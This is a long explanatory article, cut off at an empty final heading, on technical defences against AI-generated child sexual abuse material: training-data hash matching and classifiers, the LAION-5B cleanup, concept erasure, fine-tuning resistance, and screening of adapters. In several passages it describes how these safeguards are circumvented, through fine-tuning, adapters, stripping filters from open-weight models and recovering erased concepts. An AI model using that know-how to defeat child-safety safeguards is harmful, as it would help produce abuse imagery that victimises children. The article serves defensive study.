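# Technical safeguards against AI-generated child sexual abuse material

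## How can a model come to produce this material, and where can developers intervene?

AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is imagery made or altered with a generative model that depicts sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18, whether or not it shows a real child. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online and works to remove it, identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. These figures count only what analysts came across, so they are a better guide to the trend than to the total in circulation. They also exclude videos. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (IWF, 2026) gives a combined total of 8,029 images and videos for 2025.

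Technical defences can be applied at every stage of a model's life. A developer can filter the training images, alter the finished model, check users' requests and the model's outputs, and mark those outputs so that investigators can tell them from photographs. Model-sharing sites can screen the files they host. Which defences are available depends on how the model works and who has a copy of it.

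### How an image generator works

Most of the research on this problem concerns diffusion models, image generators that start from random noise and remove it step by step. In training, the developer's software takes a captioned picture and mixes in a known amount of noise:

noisy picture = a × picture + b × noise, where a² + b² = 1

When a is close to 1, the result is a slightly grainy photograph, and when it is close to 0, the result is static. The network receives the noisy picture and the caption and estimates the noise. The software compares that estimate with the noise it added and adjusts the network's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its behaviour) to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous number of pictures and at every level of noise.

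Generating an image reverses this process. The software starts from pure noise, subtracts some of the noise it estimates, and repeats, while the user's text prompt steers each estimate. Training leaves the model with associations between words and visual features rather than a library of pictures, so it can draw scenes that nobody ever photographed.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, at a small fraction of the original cost. An adapter, often called a LoRA (for "low-rank adaptation"), is cheaper still because training leaves the original weights unchanged and produces a small file of changes to add to them. Hobbyists share adapters for art styles and fictional characters, and offenders use the same technique. The UK government says in its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) that offenders train off-the-shelf models on abuse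 imagery or on the likeness of a particular child, and sell the results. The IWF found one web page with links to models built around 128 named victims.

A hosted model is one that users can reach only through its provider's service. The provider sees every prompt and image, and can refuse requests, close accounts, add new checks or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, run them on their own computer and change them. The developer cannot see how these copies are used or recall them. Users can delete any safety filter shipped with the weights, so the remaining protection has to be in the weights themselves, where fine-tuning can undo it.

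### Two sources of the capability

The first source is abusive imagery in the training data. Developers collect far too many pictures from the web for people to inspect one by one, and some can be CSAM. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), a set of guidelines from Thorn, a US non-profit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, describes this as one way a model becomes able to produce such images, and warns that a model may also replicate the particular abuse images it trained on. To remove those images, developers can compare files with lists of known CSAM and run classifiers, which are models that score new content.

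The second source, concept composition, remains even after CSAM is deleted from the training data. A model that has learned astronauts from some pictures and horses from others can draw an astronaut on a horse. Thorn argues that some models can, in the same way, combine adult sexual content with non-sexual depictions of children, even if the training set never contained an abusive image. It therefore recommended that developers of open-source models keep pictures of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content. After a year of working with companies on this, Thorn wrote in *Safety by Design* (2025) that removing CSAM from training data "isn't enough".

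Models can clearly combine concepts, but the claim that they produce this material that way is an inference. In 2024, Thorn described when and how models combine concepts as an open area of research. *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 unsolved problems in the field, starting with partial data cleaning. It cites research showing that an image model needs a critical number of training samples before it can combine a concept with others. Imperfect cleaning might therefore still work if it brings the number of samples below that threshold. However, the threshold for this material is unknown, and finding it by experiment would be illegal.

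Fine-tuning can undo a developer's data cleaning in both cases. Someone who downloads a cleaned model can train it on the kind of images the developer removed, or supply only the missing half of a combination.

### Measuring a detector

Most of these defences rely on an automatic detector at some point, and three numbers describe how well a detector works. Suppose a developer scans 10,000 images, of which 100 are abusive. The detector flags 90 of the abusive images and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones.

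- Recall is the share of the sought material that the detector finds: 90 out of 100, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags: 198 out of 9,900, or 2%.
- Precision is the share of its flags that are correct: 90 out of 288, or about 31%.

Precision depends heavily on how rare the material is. If the same detector scans a million images that contain only 100 abusive ones, it finds 90 of them but also flags almost 20,000 harmless pictures, and precision drops below half a percent. Someone must review the flagged images, or the developer must discard them all unseen. Either way, the ten missed images stay in the dataset.

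### Why ordinary safety testing breaks down

Developers can red-team a model by prompting it in many ways for output it should refuse and counting how often it fails. Testing for CSAM this way is legally restricted because a successful attempt produces the material. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) reports that Meta told Thorn that US federal law forbids creating CSAM, or attempting to, even to test a safety system, and that this limits what it can red-team for. Google said that, to the extent the law permits, it had written more than 19,000 adversarial prompts on child safety and evaluated over 700,000 model responses in 2024, but these figures don't measure how often its models failed.

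The usual substitutes for direct testing are missing too. Kale and colleagues note that no public benchmark exists for judging how well a system detects harmful prompts and outputs, because nobody may circulate the data it would need. Most organisations cannot lawfully hold CSAM, so they cannot train or check a classifier on it. The prompts that testers invent may not resemble what offenders type. Content moderators and police officers who view this material also risk lasting psychological harm, including post-traumatic stress disorder, and a test that depends on human reviewers exposes more people to that risk.

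Researchers therefore work with proxy concepts, which are harmless stand-ins. They might study whether a model can still combine two innocuous concepts after they have reduced the number of training images of one. Thorn describes a related procedure in which companies test separately whether a model can produce adult sexual content and whether it can produce realistic depictions of children. They treat a strong tendency to produce both as a warning if the model also combines concepts well. This test is sensible but crude, because it would not detect a safeguard that blocked only the combination. Results on proxies also may not carry over to CSAM, which has features, such as low production quality, that set it apart from the adult imagery most nudity filters are designed to detect.

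The United Kingdom has passed a law that addresses part of this problem. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, a government announcement, set out a plan to let ministers designate AI developers and charities such as the IWF as authorised testers. This plan led to the Technology Testing Defence in the Crime and Policing Act. According to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, the defence lets the Secretary of State permit chosen organisations to possess "CSA image generators", which are models made or adapted to produce abuse images, for an appropriate purpose such as testing what they can do. A government memorandum published by the UK Parliament describes the power more broadly, as allowing regulations to give authorised people a defence to the relevant offences.

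No one may test anything under the Act until ministers make regulations. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, and only certain provisions came into force on 29 June, as the law firm DWF explains in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The companion offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator of this kind carries up to five years in prison, but in August 2026 the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still marked it as not yet in force. Making or possessing AI-generated CSAM was already a crime under older British law, and remains one for any tester without an authorisation.

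### The Safety by Design principles

The industry's nearest thing to a common standard is the set of Safety by Design principles launched in April 2024 by Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit network for people who work on responsible technology. Portnoff and Simpson list eleven companies that have committed to the principles: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Invoke, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Hugging Face, Inflection and Teleperformance are not on that list, but their names appear on the cover of the 2024 guidelines. The commitment includes regular progress reports, and the first annual report covers April 2024 to April 2025.

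The companies supplied the information themselves, and Thorn did not audit it. Five of them pointed to transparency reports they had already published. Thorn compared promises with practice only where a company agreed, so the absence of a listed gap is very weak evidence that a large developer kept its promises.

At the *develop* stage, signatories promise to source training data responsibly and to remove and report any CSAM in it, to address the risk from depictions of children alongside adult sexual content, to stress-test models within the law, and to build in provenance marks (signed metadata or hidden watermarks that record an image's origin) that can withstand hostile users. Google said that in 2025 it found CSAM while preparing training datasets and reported it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US body that receives such reports from companies.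 Mistral AI reported that it had audited 100% of its datasets, but the figure refers to a filter for nudity and other adult content, and Thorn warns that such generic filters can miss signals specific to CSAM. Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, said that its sexual-content detector was around 95% accurate and that its age-estimation tools generally did worse. Accuracy is a poor measure when the target is rare, since a detector that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate in the example above. Metaphysic had also carried out two dry runs of red teaming but had not yet made it a regular part of development. Four companies had not yet assessed whether their provenance marks would survive attempts to remove them.

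The *deploy* principles cover release. Companies are to protect their services from abusive content and conduct, assess models for child safety before hosting them, including models built by others, and encourage developers to document the precautions they took. Anthropic, whose models did not generate images in this period, reported 859 instances of CSAM in material that users submitted, and sent 859 reports to NCMEC. Across all the signatories, Thorn counts hundreds of thousands of blocked attempts to generate harmful content, and concludes that Safety by Design is effective when companies implement it rigorously. These counts show that the filters catch some harmful content, but they are not enough to support Thorn's conclusion, because nobody can calculate what share the filters catch without knowing how many attempts got through.

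To *maintain* safety afterwards, signatories commit to removing from their platforms and search results the models and services built to produce abuse imagery or "nudify" pictures of children. They also commit to investing in research and continuing to fight CSAM on their own services. Companies removed hundreds of such models in the first year, but Thorn found that model-sharing hubs did not consistently evaluate uploads before hosting them and that search engines did not consistently de-index abusive tools.

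Much of this assessment comes from Thorn. Its Rebecca Portnoff co-wrote both the progress report and the paper on open problems, and Thorn supplies CSAM-detection software of the kind it urges developers to use. Thorn nonetheless makes specific criticisms of the companies it works with, most sharply about open-weight models. It says that developers who release weights must carry over the safeguards they apply to closed systems, such as cleaned training data and documented misuse testing, and it describes the adoption of provenance marks in open-source releases as "nearly zero". Its guidelines also ask developers to publish a child-safety section with each model. Kale and colleagues point out that disclosure helps only if release depends on having the safeguards, and at present a developer can release a model that has none.

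## Does cleaning the training data prevent it?

Developers can delete abuse images from a training set, using hash matching for known images and classifiers for the rest. Stricter cleaning also removes lawful images of either children or adult sexual content, so that the model doesn't learn both and combine them.

### Hash matching

A hash is a short string of letters and numbers that software computes from a file and that serves as its fingerprint. Matching takes four steps:

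1. An analyst at a hotline or charity confirms that an image is CSAM.
2. Software computes the image's hash, and the analyst adds it to a list.
3. The developer's software computes a hash for every image in the training set by the same method.
4. The software compares those hashes with the list, and the developer deletes and reports any matches.

The list contains no pictures, and nobody at the company has to look at one.

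Exact hashes, such as MD5 and SHA-1, depend on every bit of the file. Identical files have the same hash, but saving a picture again at slightly lower quality produces a completely different one. Exact matching therefore produces extremely few false matches but misses altered copies. A perceptual hash depends on what the picture looks like. A very simple version shrinks the picture to an 8 by 8 grid of grey squares and records whether each square is lighter or darker than the average, which gives 64 ones and zeros. A resized copy will differ in only a few of these, so the software declares a match if the number of differences is small enough. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, the best-known system, is more elaborate. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, recommends perceptual matching because it still works after someone has resized or compressed a file.

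A looser matching threshold catches more altered copies but also produces more false matches. Amazon chose a very loose one. NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, up from 67,000 the year before, and most of them came from Amazon. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg story, revealed that Amazon's reports came from a hash scan of data gathered for training. Amazon said that none of them concerned AI-generated material and that its "over-inclusive threshold" produced a high percentage of false positives. Such a threshold is defensible for cleaning data, since a developer loses almost nothing by discarding a harmless picture, but it works much less well when every match also becomes a report. NCMEC said it could do nothing with Amazon's reports because they gave almost no information about where the images came from.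 Meanwhile, journalists and legislators had taken the numbers as evidence of a surge in AI-generated imagery. According to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, at least 78% of the reports marked "Generative AI" in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated CSAM.

Companies mostly use shared hash lists. Stella Polaris' *NCMEC Hash Sharing Platform* describes the main one, which NCMEC hosts and offers to companies for free. It holds exact hashes and PhotoDNA signatures for files that NCMEC, the IWF or the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) has tagged as CSAM. Companies also contribute hashes, and Google's *Transparency Report* puts Google's contribution at about 2.6 million. But someone has to find an image and an analyst has to confirm it before it is listed. Matching will therefore miss an unreported image, however loose the threshold, unless it closely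 resembles a listed one.

### Classifiers

A classifier can detect material that nobody has reported before, because it has learned from labelled examples which features tend to mark such material. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers as a complement to hash matching, although few developers publish how accurate their classifiers are.

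Abusive images are so rare that most of what a classifier flags will be harmless. These errors matter little when the developer only wants a clean dataset, because the developer can delete everything flagged without reviewing it. If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless image in a thousand, this removes about 0.1% of the data.

### The LAION-5B case

The best-documented contaminated training set is LAION-5B, a public dataset from the German non-profit LAION. It consisted of 5.8 billion web links with captions, and developers downloaded the images themselves. LAION had filtered it for illegal content before release.

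In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory showed that the filters had failed. He combined PhotoDNA matching with exact hashes and classifiers, and found many hundreds of known images as well as new candidates that outside parties then verified (Thiel, 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*). The researchers did not view any abuse content. They relied mainly on hashing tools, reported the matches to NCMEC, and had C3P confirm them where possible (Stanford Internet Observatory, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*). The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports 1,008 validated images from a search of more than 32 million entries, a total the researchers called "a significant undercount".

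LAION withdrew the dataset at once and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, eight months later. The IWF and C3P supplied 16.2 million hashes, and Thiel supplied more. LAION already held exact hashes of the pictures behind its links, so it could compare the two sets of hashes without opening any links. According to LAION (2024), this removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had found. Many of the others were probably dead already.

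The number 2,236, which LAION calls an upper bound on the suspect links in the original dataset, is an upper bound only on those that match a known hash. LAION's figures also show how much exact matching can miss. The IWF and C3P lists accounted for at most 1,147 of the 2,236 matches, so at least 1,089 came from Thiel's hashes alone. Some of those may have been false alarms, since Thiel's list was longer than the set of validated images. Even so, a developer with 16.2 million exact hashes and nothing else would have left about half of the suspect links in place. LAION concluded that automated filters alone were not reliable enough either, and urged others who build datasets from the web to get hash lists from expert organisations.

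One version of Re-LAION-5B also leaves out links that were not on the lists but had both a very high automated score for unsafe content and suspicious words in the caption. In total, this version has about 65 million fewer links than the original. A stricter version drops about 176 million links, or 3%, to remove most sexual content of any kind.

Cleaning the dataset did not change models that developers had already trained on the old data. Thiel praised the new release but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" from distribution, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The AI company Runway took down one of these models that same week.

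Nobody knows how much the abuse images in LAION-5B, a minute fraction of the data, contributed to what those models can do. Deleting the images is still right, because every copy harms the child in the picture again, but it does not prevent concept composition.

### Keeping children and sexual content apart

Thorn advises developers to keep adult sexual content and images of children out of the same training set. This directly addresses composition, in which a model combines concepts it learned separately. A developer can remove either category or both. Removing every picture of a person would be safer still. One research team did this and could not get its model to produce people at all, but few customers would want an image generator with that limitation.

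Runway now says that it uses hash matching, child-safety classifiers and moderation by language models to keep sexual content involving minors or adults out of its training data (McDowell, 2026, *Our Approach to Child Safety*). The commitment is clear, but the company gives no figure there for how much gets past the filters. There is some reason to ask for one, because an earlier generator could still produce explicit pictures even though its developers had left out the images that scored highest for sexual content.

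Only the other half of the proposal, removing children, has had a thorough public test. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, chose it because "a person under 18" is much easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". They first asked whether software can find the children. They compared more than 20 detectors, including programs that estimate age from faces, models that answer questions about a picture, and searches for words such as "toddler" in captions. The main benchmark was 10,000 captioned pictures of people, about a sixth of which showed a child. Drawings counted, and so did pictures of only part of a child's body. These were the detectors with the highest recall of each type:

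| What the detector reads | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 58.8% | 5.9% | 66.7% |
| Image only | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62.0% |
| Image and caption | 93.9% | 35.0% | 35.2% |

The combined detector flags a picture if either of its component detectors does, so it misses less but raises more false alarms. For example, a crude search for "brat" also flags every caption that contains "celebration".

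Even with a recall of 93.9%, the detector would leave millions of pictures of children in a dataset of commercial size. If 7% of 2 billion pictures show children, it would miss about 8.5 million of those 140 million. It also removes many pictures that don't show children. When Creţu and colleagues ran it over a full dataset of 2.3 million pictures, it removed 27% of them. Based on their estimates of how many showed children, roughly three in four of the removed pictures did not.

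### Measuring what filtering achieves

The next question was whether the children left behind were enough for a model to learn from. Creţu and colleagues define security by the number of attempts a misuser needs. Let r be the probability that one attempt produces the unwanted image. All of n independent attempts fail with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. The measure is the smallest n for which

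1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ α

where α is the chosen level of certainty, here 95%. With invented values, r = 0.2 gives 14 attempts and r = 0.001 gives 2,995.

Whether 2,995 attempts is a lot depends on who controls the model. On a hosted service, the provider could notice thousands of failed requests and close the account. On a private computer that needs ten seconds per image, that many attempts take a little over eight hours. Creţu and colleagues therefore propose judging a defence by whether the time to alter the model, plus the time to make and check n images, exceeds a very long period, such as 20 years. To meet that standard, a defence has to make n enormous for a hosted model, or make altering an open-weight model about as laborious as training a new one. The formula somewhat overstates the defence's strength because it treats attempts as independent, whereas a person learns from failures.

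To estimate r, they trained image generators from scratch on two datasets, one of 2.3 million pictures and one of 34.3 million pictures containing faces. For each dataset, they trained one model on all the pictures and another on those left after filtering, keeping the training otherwise as similar as they could. They used a child wearing glasses as a proxy for CSAM because glasses, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is and whether viewers take them for a child. Paid raters then judged the generated images.

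Filtering made the proxy harder to produce, but not by much. On the smaller dataset, 12 prompts were enough for a 95% chance of success, so more than one attempt in five worked. On the larger one, nine were enough. Koltermann (2026) puts the added effort at up to about ten prompts in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, a summary from CISPA, the German research centre where Creţu works.

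The apparent age of the people in the pictures changed more. After allowing for differences in style and quality, raters judged the children in the filtered models' pictures to be at least six years older. The average apparent age rose from between seven and eight to around 14 or 15, which is still legally a child. This suggests that filtering reduced the model's ability to depict young children more than its ability to depict teenagers.

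Later fine-tuning undid most of this protection and could add a concept even to a model whose training data had never included it.

Filtering also affected images it was not meant to prevent. Models trained on the filtered face dataset were worse at generating playgrounds, probably because most playground pictures with a face in them show a child. When prompted for a mother, filtered models generated older women, and those trained on the filtered face dataset more often generated women in the style of a painting. Standard measures of image quality hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed these effects. Creţu and colleagues also tried a more selective filter with fewer false alarms, which fixed some of these problems but caused others.

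### How far the result carries

Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering children out of the training data gives limited protection to hosted models and none to open-weight ones. The conclusion about open-weight models is firmer because it doesn't depend on how good the detector is. If fine-tuning can restore a concept that was never in the data, better filtering won't help once anyone can change the weights.

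The number 12 is much less certain. Glasses are common in ordinary photographs and easy to add to a face. Sexual abuse imagery is more complex and might take more attempts to generate. The test for success was also lenient, since an image counted if a rater was even slightly confident that it showed a child with glasses. On the other hand, commercial generators might need fewer attempts. They learn from billions of pictures, so the same filter would miss far more images of children, and larger models generalise better. The drop from 12 prompts to nine on the larger dataset is consistent with this, although the two datasets differ in more than size.

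Creţu and colleagues also tested filtering on its own and did not measure its effect in combination with other safeguards. On a hosted service, each extra attempt gives the provider's other checks another chance to catch the user, so a small obstacle may be more useful alongside those checks than alone.

The experiment's largest gap is that it removed children from the training data but not sexual content. Runway and others exclude sexual content, and the experiment provides little evidence about how well that works. I expect the side effects to be milder, since a company that bans sexual images loses little if its model draws them badly. But explicit content is harder to define than childhood, so it is harder to filter completely.

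Göller and Steinebach, two researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer SIT, examined the images that unmodified models produce by accident. They generated 400,000 synthetic erotic images with six widely used generators, and every prompt explicitly asked for adults. ATHENE (2026), the cybersecurity research centre to which the institute belongs, reports that all six nevertheless produced images of people whom the researchers classified as minors. In the worst case, the share was 36%. Judging age from a picture is error-prone, particularly around 18, so the exact percentage is somewhat uncertain. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the training data from other differences between the generators. It does show that models already in wide use can combine sexual content with the appearance of minors, even when the user asks for adults.

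## Can a trained model be made unable to produce it, and can altered models be found?

Cleaning the training data does not change a model that has already been trained. The developer can retrain the model from scratch or modify it directly, and model-sharing sites can check the altered versions that users upload.

### Unlearning images and erasing concepts

Exact unlearning produces a model that behaves as if it had never seen certain training images. For a model trained in the usual way, only retraining without those images achieves this. Each image slightly changes a huge number of weights, which affects what the model learns from every later image, so nobody can work out afterwards how much to subtract from each weight. Retraining also takes a lot of computing time. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that training one early generator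 on filtered data took 150,000 graphics-processor hours.

Approximate unlearning adjusts a trained model until it behaves as if it had never learned the unwanted material. For image generators, this usually means concept erasure, which changes the model's weights or internal activity so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. Kale and colleagues argue that CSAM requires exact unlearning because approximate methods give only probabilistic guarantees.

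Exact unlearning is a reasonable standard for the abuse images themselves, which should leave no trace in a model. But a model that has never seen such an image may still be able to compose one, so exact unlearning would not guarantee that it can't. In a test on adult nudity, Gandikota and colleagues ran 4,703 prompts through an early generator and got 796 images with exposed body parts. A successor trained on filtered data produced 417, and the original generator produced 134 after erasure. Erasure reduced the output more than filtering and retraining did, but the filter had probably let some explicit images through, so this was not a test of exact unlearning.

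Many erasure methods also need only a description of the concept in words, so a developer can attempt erasure without possessing any illegal images.

### How erasure works

Suppose a developer wants a model to stop imitating Van Gogh. Erased Stable Diffusion, the method that Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023, fine-tunes a copy of the model and keeps the original unchanged for reference. When the prompt names the artist, the copy learns to give this noise estimate:

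ε(x, t) − η[ε(x, c, t) − ε(x, t)]

- x is the noisy picture, and t is the current step of the denoising process.
- c is the text that names the concept, here "Van Gogh".
- ε(x, c, t) is the original model's noise estimate when it reads that text, and ε(x, t) is its estimate without any text.
- η (eta) is the strength of the erasure.

The part in brackets is what the artist's name adds to the estimate. Subtracting it steers the picture away from the style. If the original model estimates the noise in one spot as 0.5 without the name and 0.6 with it, the copy is trained to estimate 0.4 when η is 1, and 0.2 when η is 3. The model generates the training pictures, so the developer doesn't need to collect any.

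Gandikota and colleagues tested erasure on the styles of five modern artists. They showed 13 people real works by an artist and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that another picture was by the same artist. Other real works scored 3.85 on average. The unaltered model's imitations scored 3.21, and pictures made after erasure scored 1.12.

A faster approach edits the weights directly. A prompt influences the picture through cross-attention layers, in which each part of the picture draws information from the words. Two sets of weights in these layers, called keys and values, translate the words into a form the layers can use. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the basic calculation, which is to find the new weights W that minimise

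‖W c_erase − W₀ c_target‖²

Here W₀ is the original weights, c_erase is the numerical representation of "Van Gogh", and c_target is the representation of a harmless replacement such as "painting". The edited model treats the artist's name roughly as if the user had typed the replacement. A formula gives the edited weights W in one step, with no training. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) uses this approach to remove some artists while protecting others that the developer lists.

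Other methods leave the model's weights unchanged and intervene while it is running. *ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) runs the model on a pair of prompts, one with the unwanted concept and one without. It records the model's activations, which are the numbers its layers pass on, and finds the small portion that responds more strongly to the concept. Whenever the model later generates a picture, the software replaces that portion with averages from the run without the concept and leaves the rest unchanged.

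Run-time methods are quick to set up and suit a hosted service, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave them out. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by building the intervention into the model. They replace a layer that all text information must pass through with one that separates the information into distinct features, then disable the features tied to the unwanted concept. On their largest model, which has 12 billion parameters, this removed artistic styles up to 21 percentage points more accurately than earlier methods. A built-in change is harder to leave out, but it may not survive further training.

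### How often the concept returns, and what else is lost

The newer methods do well on their inventors' own tests. Before ActErase was used to erase Van Gogh's style, a classifier identified him as the most likely artist for 80% of the pictures meant to be in that style. Afterwards it never did, although he was still among its five most likely artists for 10% of the pictures. Image quality, measured by how closely the statistics of generated pictures match those of real ones, improved slightly. Objects were harder to erase. Sun and colleagues erased four, including churches and garbage trucks, and each still appeared in 0.2% to 4.2% of the pictures meant to show it. The classifier recognised other objects in only 78% to 85% of cases, and image quality got worse for three of the four erasures.

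Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, compared 13 methods on five harmless concepts: dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles. They measured how often each method removed a concept named in the prompt, and how often the concept returned when the prompt didn't name it. They also checked whether the model could still draw closely related things, such as donkeys when the erased concept was horses. The table gives the averages for the unaltered model and four of the methods. SEOT and SLD act at run time, and STEREO is a fine-tuning method designed to withstand attacks.

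| Method | Removed when named | Returned when not named | Related concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 58.7% | 100% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |

None of the 13 methods removed more than 90% of the target while keeping more than 80% of the related concepts. Wang and colleagues argue that better engineering can't fully solve this, because a model represents related concepts with overlapping patterns of activity. Under certain assumptions they prove that

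damage ≥ κ(1 − p) / L

Damage is the average change in the model's internal activity for other concepts. κ (kappa) is the share of the target's activity patterns that overlap with those of other concepts, p is the highest probability that the target still appears for any prompt, and L is how sensitive the pictures are to changes in activity. If there is any overlap, perfect erasure must cause some damage. The measurements fit this. For castles, the estimated overlap was 0.27, and the model kept 32% of its ability to draw related buildings after STEREO erased the concept. For dogs, the estimated overlap was 0.89, and the model kept less than 2% of its ability to draw puppies and labradors.

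The proof assumes that strong erasure must shift all of the target's activity patterns by some minimum amount. Wang and colleagues checked this assumption with six methods, but only for horses, and they tested no harmful concepts. If the result carries over to harmful concepts, CSAM is a difficult target because it overlaps with both ordinary pictures of children and adult sexual content. The choice is easier for a company that bans all sexual images, because it can erase sexual content as a whole and accept the damage to adult sexual content.

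Wang and colleagues could check their results by counting horses, but the law limits such testing for CSAM, so evidence that erasure works on CSAM has to come from proxies.

People can recover erased concepts, sometimes by accident, as Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) found in *Unstable Unlearning*. Gandikota and colleagues were therefore too optimistic when they originally said that users could not circumvent erasure even with the model's weights.

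### Erasure on Civitai

Civitai, a site where people share image models, also runs a browser-based image generator. According to *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026), Civitai uses a form of concept unlearning to keep this generator from producing CSAM. The setting is favourable for erasure because Civitai controls the service that runs the models. Suriyakumar and colleagues don't report how often the safeguard fails, and the safeguard doesn't address harmful models that users upload for others to download.

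Civitai depends on reports from users and outside organisations to find harmful models. It told Thorn that it removes a model once someone flags it, and adds the model's hash to an internal list that blocks re-uploads (Portnoff, 2025, *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*). Someone who reports a model must provide evidence that it produced the offending content. This limits frivolous reports, but it means that the site usually learns of a harmful model only after someone has used it.

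### Making a model resist harmful fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can restore what a developer has removed from a model, so several research teams are trying to build models that resist it. One idea is a "self-destructing" model, which loses its other abilities if someone trains it towards a forbidden task. Kale and colleagues note that researchers first proposed this for classifiers and have since explored similar approaches for diffusion models. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) aims to stop a model from relearning an erased concept, and *GIFT* (2025) aims to "immunise" a model against malicious fine-tuning while preserving its safe concepts.

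*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a method that blocks the weight changes most likely to bring an erased concept back. In its main example, Van Gogh's style stayed erased while the model learned from unrelated pictures. This is useful for developers who want to keep updating a model without undoing its safeguards. Stopping an offender who deliberately trains a model on abuse images is much harder.

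To make a model resist a particular kind of training, developers often have to run that training themselves and adjust the model until the training no longer works, which they can't lawfully do with CSAM. Kale and colleagues also found little work on stopping someone from training a model on two separate concepts at once, and no adequate way to prevent harmful adapters. Nobody has yet shown that an open-weight model can reliably resist fine-tuning by an offender.

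### Screening adapters by their response to noise

Sites that host adapters can still try to detect harmful ones before anyone downloads them. They can't generate sample images to check, and descriptions are a poor guide. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) examined 63,288 adapters from one large site and found that only 21% came with detailed records of their training.

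Suriyakumar and colleagues, a team that includes researchers from MIT and Thorn, developed a method called Gaussian probing, which tests an adapter without producing a picture:

1. Software adds the adapter to the base model it was made for.
2. It feeds the model random noise, without a prompt.
3. The model runs its usual denoising steps while the software records the activations in selected layers. The software never converts the result into an image.
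4. It repeats this with fresh noise and averages the recordings, which gives a fixed-length list of numbers.
5. A simple classifier, trained on the lists of adapters whose purpose is already known, decides whether the new one looks ordinary, adult or abusive.

In its simplest form, the list of numbers is

F = (1 / mT) × Σⱼ Σₜ H(νⱼ, t)

where νⱼ (nu) is one of m noise samples, T is the number of denoising steps, and H(νⱼ, t) is the set of activations recorded at step t. An adapter trained on a particular kind of picture shifts these averages in a characteristic way. The noise has nothing to do with how anyone trained the adapter, so the result should depend mainly on what the adapter does.

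The team first tested Gaussian probing on adapters they had trained themselves, 1,000 on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography. It separated the two groups well. A classifier that used the raw weights also did well, and sometimes did better. However, on two of the three base models, this classifier could also distinguish adapters trained on different sets of ordinary pictures, which suggests that it was partly recognising quirks of the datasets. Gaussian probing mostly couldn't do this on those two models, which suggests that it was responding to the content.

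The main test used 126 adapters specialised for CSAM from three model families (18, 34 and 74 adapters), which authorised bodies held and the researchers never possessed. For comparison, the team took about 1,000 ordinary and adult adapters from a public site. Gaussian probing detected all 126 harmful adapters. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the ordinary ones for two of the families and 4.21% for the third. Security and computing constraints limited the team to four noise samples for the third family, compared with 512 for the others, which may explain some of the difference. Gaussian probing also flagged roughly 2% to 4% of the adult adapters, but some of those may have been trained on abuse images.

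This is the strongest direct evidence for any of the measures in this section, because the researchers tested the method on the kind of model it is meant to detect. But the samples are small. Even if the 18 adapters in the smallest group were a random sample, a method that found all of them could still have a true miss rate of up to about 15%. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn that their results show the groups are separable in the current data, but do not establish near-perfect detection in deployment. They also looked only for adapters trained directly on abuse images, and a model can become harmful in other ways.

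False flags would be a practical problem on a large site. Suppose it receives 100,000 adapters, of which 100 are harmful. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a method that caught all 100 would also flag about 1,000 harmless adapters, so only about one flag in 11 would be correct. At a rate of 4.21%, about one in 43 would be correct. Reviewers can't settle these cases by generating images, so they would need other evidence, such as the uploader's history. The method is therefore better suited to deciding which adapters to hold back for review than to accusing anyone of a crime.

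### Reading the weights directly

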